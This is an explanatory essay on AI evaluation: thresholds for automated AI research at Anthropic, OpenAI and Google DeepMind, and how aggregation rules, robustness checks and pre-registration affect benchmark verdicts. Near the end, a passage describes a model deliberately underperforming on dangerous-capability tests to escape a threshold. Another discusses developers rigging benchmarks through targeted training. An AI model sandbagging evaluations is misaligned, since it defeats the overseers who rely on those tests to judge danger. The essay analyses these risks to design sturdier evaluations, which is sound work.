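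Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the public wording made the verdict look clearer than it was.

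METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two reports on 5 November, and Cotra concluded the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

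The difference between a current ratio of 1.9 and one of 2.1 matters much less under this approach. A company that measures a ratio of 1.7 and has good reason to expect faster growth can declare the threshold met before the doubling happens. That is useful in an early warning because measuring a change in growth takes months.

But outsiders can check an expectation only if they can see the forecast behind it. Anthropic showed METR forecasts for a future model, and METR could not publish them. A company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could also adopt a more cautious forecast. This would be harder if the company had to publish a range for its expected growth rate and later compare it with the results.

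### A steady index at Google DeepMind

The same kind of measure gave the opposite result at Google DeepMind. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

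This doesn't contradict METR's findings. AI may have sped up research at Anthropic and not at Google DeepMind, or the two indices may contain different tests. Google DeepMind's result shows that a company can use AI for most of its programming without its index growing faster. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. However, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in November.

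### Limits based on loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using a different measure to control the pace of AI development. In November 2026, he published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. For each token, testers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these numbers, so a lower loss means better predictions.

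Companies often express loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss when the loss is calculated with natural logarithms. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it 50% would have a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write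 code and solve science problems, among other things.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on a Japanese news site, lists some of the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on AECI. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on AECI.

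Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic released the first and last about eight months apart, so AECI rose at about 15 points a year, as fast as Anthropic's overall trend before October 2025. A limit based only on loss would not have detected this rise.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can change its loss figure by changing how it sets up training or formats the evaluation, and that a limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so companies' figures aren't directly comparable. A common limit would need a shared test. Otherwise, each company would have to set a limit on its own scale.

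These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements, so the result depends on how they are combined. Suppose the limits are a loss of 0.89 and an AECI score of 145. If the rule stops any model that crosses either limit, it stops both GPT-4.5 and o3. If a model has to cross both, the rule stops neither, because GPT-4.5 scores below 145 and o3 has a loss above 0.89. The first rule would detect progress from both stages of training, though it would also stop GPT-4.5, which was weaker than o1.

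AECI would also be a poor limit on its own. Developers can tune models to its benchmarks, and METR notes that those benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Kaplan proposes tracking several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share this data with other developers and continue to support outside auditors. The proposal doesn't resolve what should happen when the measures give conflicting results.

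### A common threshold for the rate of progress

Anterola and colleagues want companies to adopt a shared minimum standard for automated AI research, though each company could set a stricter one. They base the standard on the rate of AI progress because automated research has no single path to harm and could make several other dangers worse, including concentration of power and loss of control over AI. Their procedure is to measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and determine whether a new model breaks it. They argue that outsiders could audit such a threshold and that it would cover the language Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use.

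The Anthropic case shows that the companies would first have to agree on an index, the assumptions about its scale, and whether internal models count. Old scores can change when Epoch AI refits its index, so a company near the threshold could cross it, or drop back below it, without releasing anything. Freezing a version of the index before each assessment would prevent this.

The baseline also needs to stay fixed. If a company reset it every year, its growth rate could rise by a factor of 1.8 each year without ever reaching the threshold of doubling. After two years, the company would be making progress more than three times as fast.

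Measuring each company against its own past can also be unfair. Suppose one company's index has always risen by 25 points a year, while another's annual gain increases from 10 points to 20. Only the second company crosses a twofold threshold, although the first is still improving faster. Using the whole industry's trend as the baseline would treat them equally, but it could hide a real speed-up at one company. METR's estimates of 1.9 and 1.4 lead to opposite verdicts under a threshold of, say, 1.5.

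A rate threshold is also slow, because a new trend takes time to establish. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year and growth suddenly doubles. The company finishes a new model every two months, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. Even if we know the old rate exactly, the 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old will run from about 1.3 to 2.7 after six months, and from about 1.7 to 2.3 after a year. Clear evidence of a doubling could take more than a year to arrive, and in that time each new model would gain about twice as much as usual. A lower threshold, such as 1.5, would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

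Even an accurate rate doesn't show how dangerous the models already are. If some dangerous level of ability is 60 points away, a company gaining 30 points a year will reach it in two years, and one gaining 15 will reach it in four without ever speeding up. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this, since its alternative condition, replacing the company's research staff, depends on what models can do rather than how fast they improve. A shared minimum standard would also need to limit capability as well as its growth.

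## Checking whether a verdict depends on the rule

METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ran from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions that the data couldn't settle. An author or auditor can look for the same kind of dependence in any verdict based on combined test scores. Checks that cover many rules at once are a sensible place to start, because if a verdict passes them, nobody has to argue about which of those rules is right.

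### Checks that cover many rules at once

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every task. Any rule in which a higher task score never lowers the combined score will rank the dominant model at least as high as the other, whatever the weights. For example, model C dominates the weaker newcomer D.

*LivingArena* (2026) has language models test one another and scores each model on both asking and answering questions. GPT-5.5 came first on both scores, so it stayed first however the two were weighted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview was second on answering alone but fell to fifth once asking had a quarter of the weight.

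On a long suite, even a much better model will probably score lower on a few tasks, sometimes by chance. If the tasks are equally important, the auditor can instead sort each model's scores from lowest to highest and compare them position by position. Suppose a model scores 25, 60, 70, 75 and 78 on the five tasks in the A/B/C table. It beats C on tasks 4 and 5, but C's sorted scores are at least as high in every position. So every rule that ignores which task a score came from, such as the plain mean, a percentile or the minimum, will rank C higher or equal.

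Comparing sorted scores doesn't cover rules that count how many tasks each model wins. A model scoring 31, 20 and 10 on three tasks has higher sorted scores than one scoring 9, 30 and 19, but loses to it on two of the three tasks.

If neither model is ahead in every position, the auditor can add up the sorted scores, starting with the worst:

| Scores added | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | **62** | 25 |
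| Lowest two | 70 | **125** | 97 |
| Lowest three | 160 | **189** | 172 |
| Lowest four | **255** | 254 | 250 |
| All five | **350** | 320 | 330 |

If one model's running totals, added from its lowest score up, are all at least as high as another's, it will rank at least as high under every rule that weights tests equally and never rewards uneven scores. These rules include the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, the minimum, and the average of the lowest few scores. Percentiles and trimmed means don't qualify, because they can rise when a model gets worse at its weakest task and better at a middling one.

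No model has the highest total in every row, so the winner depends on the rule. Comparing the models' minimums and means is a quick way to see this in advance, because the first total is a model's lowest score and the last is five times its mean. A model must lead on both to lead in every row.

For a danger threshold, where high scores matter most, the auditor should add the scores from highest to lowest. The running totals are then 95, 190, 280, 340 and 350 for A, 80, 158, 233, 305 and 330 for C, and 66, 131, 195, 258 and 320 for B. A has the highest total at every step, and B has the lowest. If the tasks have equal weight, A is therefore the most dangerous and B the least under the arithmetic mean, the maximum and every power mean between them. The table settles this ranking, but it doesn't settle which system is the best purchase or establish how high a score is dangerous.

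Statisticians call the position-by-position test first-order stochastic dominance and the running-total test second-order stochastic dominance. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to several quality measures at once, some of which may only rank results. One classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) dominates another if its average value is at least as high under every scoring function that respects which results are better and, where the measures allow it, which improvements are larger. Linear programming can check this, and a permutation test estimates whether the result could be an accident of the datasets chosen.

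Jansen and colleagues' method leaves two classifiers unranked when the evidence is unclear, and they advise against combining scores into one number unless the problem provides a way to do it. That is good advice for a research paper that compares methods in general. But a buyer has to choose a model, and one who knows how many queries belong to each task can use those counts to combine the scores.

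### Finding the smallest change that reverses the verdict

When no model dominates, the auditor can measure how easily the verdict changes. A simple first check is to drop one task at a time and recompute the means. Model A still has the highest mean when task 1, 3, 4 or 5 is dropped, but it ties with Model B at 63.75 when task 2 is dropped.

Resampling is a harsher test. Across all 3,125 possible draws of five tasks from the table, allowing repeats, A has the highest mean in 60%, B in 26% and C in 14%. B wins whenever task 5 appears more than once. Here we treat the five tasks as a random sample of the work that matters, and the percentages don't measure abilities that no task covers.

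The auditor can also resample the questions within each task. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues did this for majority rankings based on accuracy, response time and answer length. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. A report may therefore support a claim about the winner but not about the order of the models below it. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) gives each model's distribution of ranks under the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the median.

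For a weighted mean, a short formula gives the smallest shift of weight from one task to another that would close a lead:

shift = lead / (largest task difference − smallest task difference).

A leads B by 6 points on average. The difference ranges from +30 on task 2 to −52 on task 5, so moving 6/82 of the total weight (7.3 percentage points) from task 2 to task 5 produces a tie. (If the extra weight comes equally from the other four tasks, task 5 needs 28.3% of the total weight to produce a tie.) The auditor can also limit the weights to a reasonable range and find the worst case within it. If every task must have between 15% and 25% of the weight, A always wins, but its lead over B can be as small as 0.3 points.

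The same search works for danger thresholds. With a threshold of 90, A has three scores at or above it, so the any-task rule would still flag A if any two tasks were removed. A report that gave only the verdicts "A is best" and "A is dangerous" would not show how much more robust the second is to removing tasks.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) applies this kind of search to leaderboards based on head-to-head comparisons. On the major language-model leaderboards, changing fewer than 1% of the comparisons was enough to change the top model. This is a worst case, because the method picks the most influential comparisons, and random errors would rarely be concentrated there. More changes were needed when the test accounted for confidence intervals. The result is most worrying where someone could add or remove votes deliberately.

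### How often the rule matters in practice

Studies usually measure agreement between two rankings with the Kendall correlation, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) ranked 18 image-recognition methods on 19 tasks and compared the plain mean with seven alternatives, including the geometric mean and average rank. Each alternative's ranking had a correlation above 0.87 with the mean's, so none reversed more than about ten of the 153 pairs of methods.

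Two years later, Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 models on the same 19 tasks and found that rankings based on a single task had an average correlation of only about 0.60 with the full ranking. Some correlations were negative. This result is much less reassuring than the earlier one, but the two are compatible because replacing 19 tasks with one is a far bigger change than replacing one average with another. On a different suite, which tests models that handle long inputs, leaving out one task changed the leader in two of the four cases the paper lists.

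Several recent suites resemble the 2019 one:

- *FinTrace* (2026), which tests AI agents on financial work, averages nine measures. Dropping any one of them, using the median or rebalancing the weights gave correlations of at least 0.974, which means reversing about 1% of pairs.
- *AgentPulse* (2026) ranks 50 agents using four weighted factors. Changing one weight by ten percentage points moved no agent by more than one place.
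- *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) found stable rankings wherever it could test them, but most combinations of task and language had too few datasets to test.

Agreement between rules is weak evidence that a verdict doesn't depend on the rule if the rules are nearly the same. *DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models on building interactive data dashboards, got the same order from average win rates and from the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles Elo ratings. But *fev-bench* (2025) shows that these two methods and average rank always give the same order when every model attempts every task. An auditor should compare rules that respond to different features of the scores, such as the mean and the average of the lowest scores.

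*DashArena*'s other checks are more informative. Weighting each topic equally swapped the ranks of only two models, whose error bars already overlapped. Rankings based on random sets of 25 of the 120 tasks had an average correlation of 0.81 with the full ranking, which rose to 0.945 for sets of 100. The same three models led in every set of 100, but each of those sets left out only a sixth of the tasks.

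Two rankings can also correlate highly but have different winners. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard and tested the effect of removing MMLU-Pro, which ranked models almost exactly as another benchmark did. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.946 with the original, but the original leader fell to fourth. With that many models, that correlation allows about 280,000 pairs of models to switch order.

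Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. When they kept the weights close to equal, the leader changed in 12%. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st in mathematics. They conclude that the choice of benchmarks matters more than the weights, but they don't compare the two directly, since they report mainly correlations for the choice of benchmarks and changes of leader for the weights.

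The amount of disagreement also depends on how varied the tasks are. *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked 304 models on a broad Chinese-language suite under three sets of weights, one favouring general language, one professional knowledge and one reasoning. The gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 11.4 places, compared with about 5 on older suites. This is less than 4% of the list, but it matters at the top, where Gemini 3 Pro ranked first under the general weights and twelfth when reasoning, mathematics and agent tasks had 70% of the weight.

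A fitted index can disagree with a leaderboard in the same way. *AI Cartography* (2026) estimated a general ability score for each model and compared the result with the published ranking. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. *AI Cartography* attributes the difference to noise in the leaderboard, although errors in the fitted index could also cause it.

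These checks matter much more for a claim that one model leads another by half a point than for a claim that it is among the best ten. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) took pairs of models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other, and rescored them on questions that showed little sign of favouring one family over another among models of equal overall ability. On four of five benchmarks, this reversed the order of more pairs than rescoring on a random selection of questions did, while the overall rankings stayed stable.

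### What each rule rewards

Once developers know the rule, they can train for it. Under a mean, they benefit most from working on whichever task offers the largest gain. Model B trails A by 30 points in total, so raising its score on task 5 from 62 to 100 would put it first. Under the minimum, developers gain nothing by improving any task except the weakest, while the maximum encourages specialisation because only the best score counts.

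In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put it first. They assumed that the model would then get a perfect score on those tasks and that its other scores would stay the same. The figures for the typical model were:

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
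| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean win rate is hardest to rig because a developer has to overtake many rivals on many tasks, and a huge gain on one task counts no more than a narrow win. Finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to rig is also NP-hard under this rule, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case, but this offers little protection because ordinary software found the answer for both of these suites.

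Models already near the top also matter more than the typical model, because their developers have the most reason to cheat. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough for three of the 22 models under the mean, two under the median, and one under each of the other rules. That one is presumably the existing leader, which needs no training. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks would be enough for 0.98% of models under the mean, 0.49% under the mean win rate, and 0.33% under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority therefore protects the top of that leaderboard best, although the mean win rate has the higher figure in the table.

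Resistance to this kind of training is only one consideration in choosing a rule. Stanford's HELM project adopted the mean win rate because its tests used different scales. It switched to mean scores for a 2025 leaderboard because win rates depend on which models are compared and are sensitive to tiny differences in scores.

When tests measure dangerous capabilities, the incentive is to score low. Model Q scored 58, 56, 54, 52 and 51 on the five steps of a harmful project, with a threshold of 50. Under the all-tasks rule, it could avoid being judged dangerous by deliberately losing two points on the last step. Under the mean, it would have to lose 22 points, but it could lose them all on one step. Under the any-task rule, it would have to underperform on every step, which gives testers five chances to notice.

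Chance and targeted training can both shift any headline figure that depends on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's 2025 suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range the best models were passing through that year. Two extra successes would raise a model's success rate in that range by 14 percentage points. The tasks' topics were public and leaned towards hacking contests and machine learning, which developers were already training models to do. The piece doesn't accuse any developer of targeting the test.

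The time-horizon formula also magnifies small gains. A commenter on that post noted that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 75% of the tasks and GPT-5 on 70%, yet Opus 4.5's time horizon was about twice as long. A METR researcher replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks are among the main reasons people read too much into time horizons. METR has since added longer tasks, but an auditor should still recalculate any horizon without the few tasks that affect it most.

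### Fixing the rule before the results

An author who chooses the rule after seeing the scores can often choose the winner. The developers of A, B and C could each announce first place, A's by the mean, B's by the minimum and C's by the 25th percentile, each with a reasonable argument for the rule. Readers who see only one announcement can't tell how many other rules the developer tried.

The remedy is to publish the rule before running the tests. "The average score" leaves too much open, so the published rule should also specify the tasks, the scale and weights, the number of attempts, how to treat failed or missing runs, and any threshold. Jansen and colleagues note that using several quality measures together also gives an author less freedom to pick a convenient one.

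A fixed rule can turn out to be bad, for instance if a task proves impossible or every model gets full marks. The author should then be free to change it, but should publish the results under both versions and explain the change. Another objection is that a published rule tells developers what to train for. Keeping the questions secret solves most of that problem, but the rule itself needs to be public so that outsiders can check the verdict.

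Publishing every task score lets readers apply their own weights and repeat the checks above. For dangerous capabilities, however, detailed scores could help criminals choose a model or find the step where they need other help. A developer could give the score for each named task to an outside auditor and publish only the scores, sorted from highest to lowest, without the task names. Outsiders could still calculate the running totals and count the scores above the threshold, but they would have to rely on the auditor to judge whether the tasks above the threshold together form a complete route to harm.
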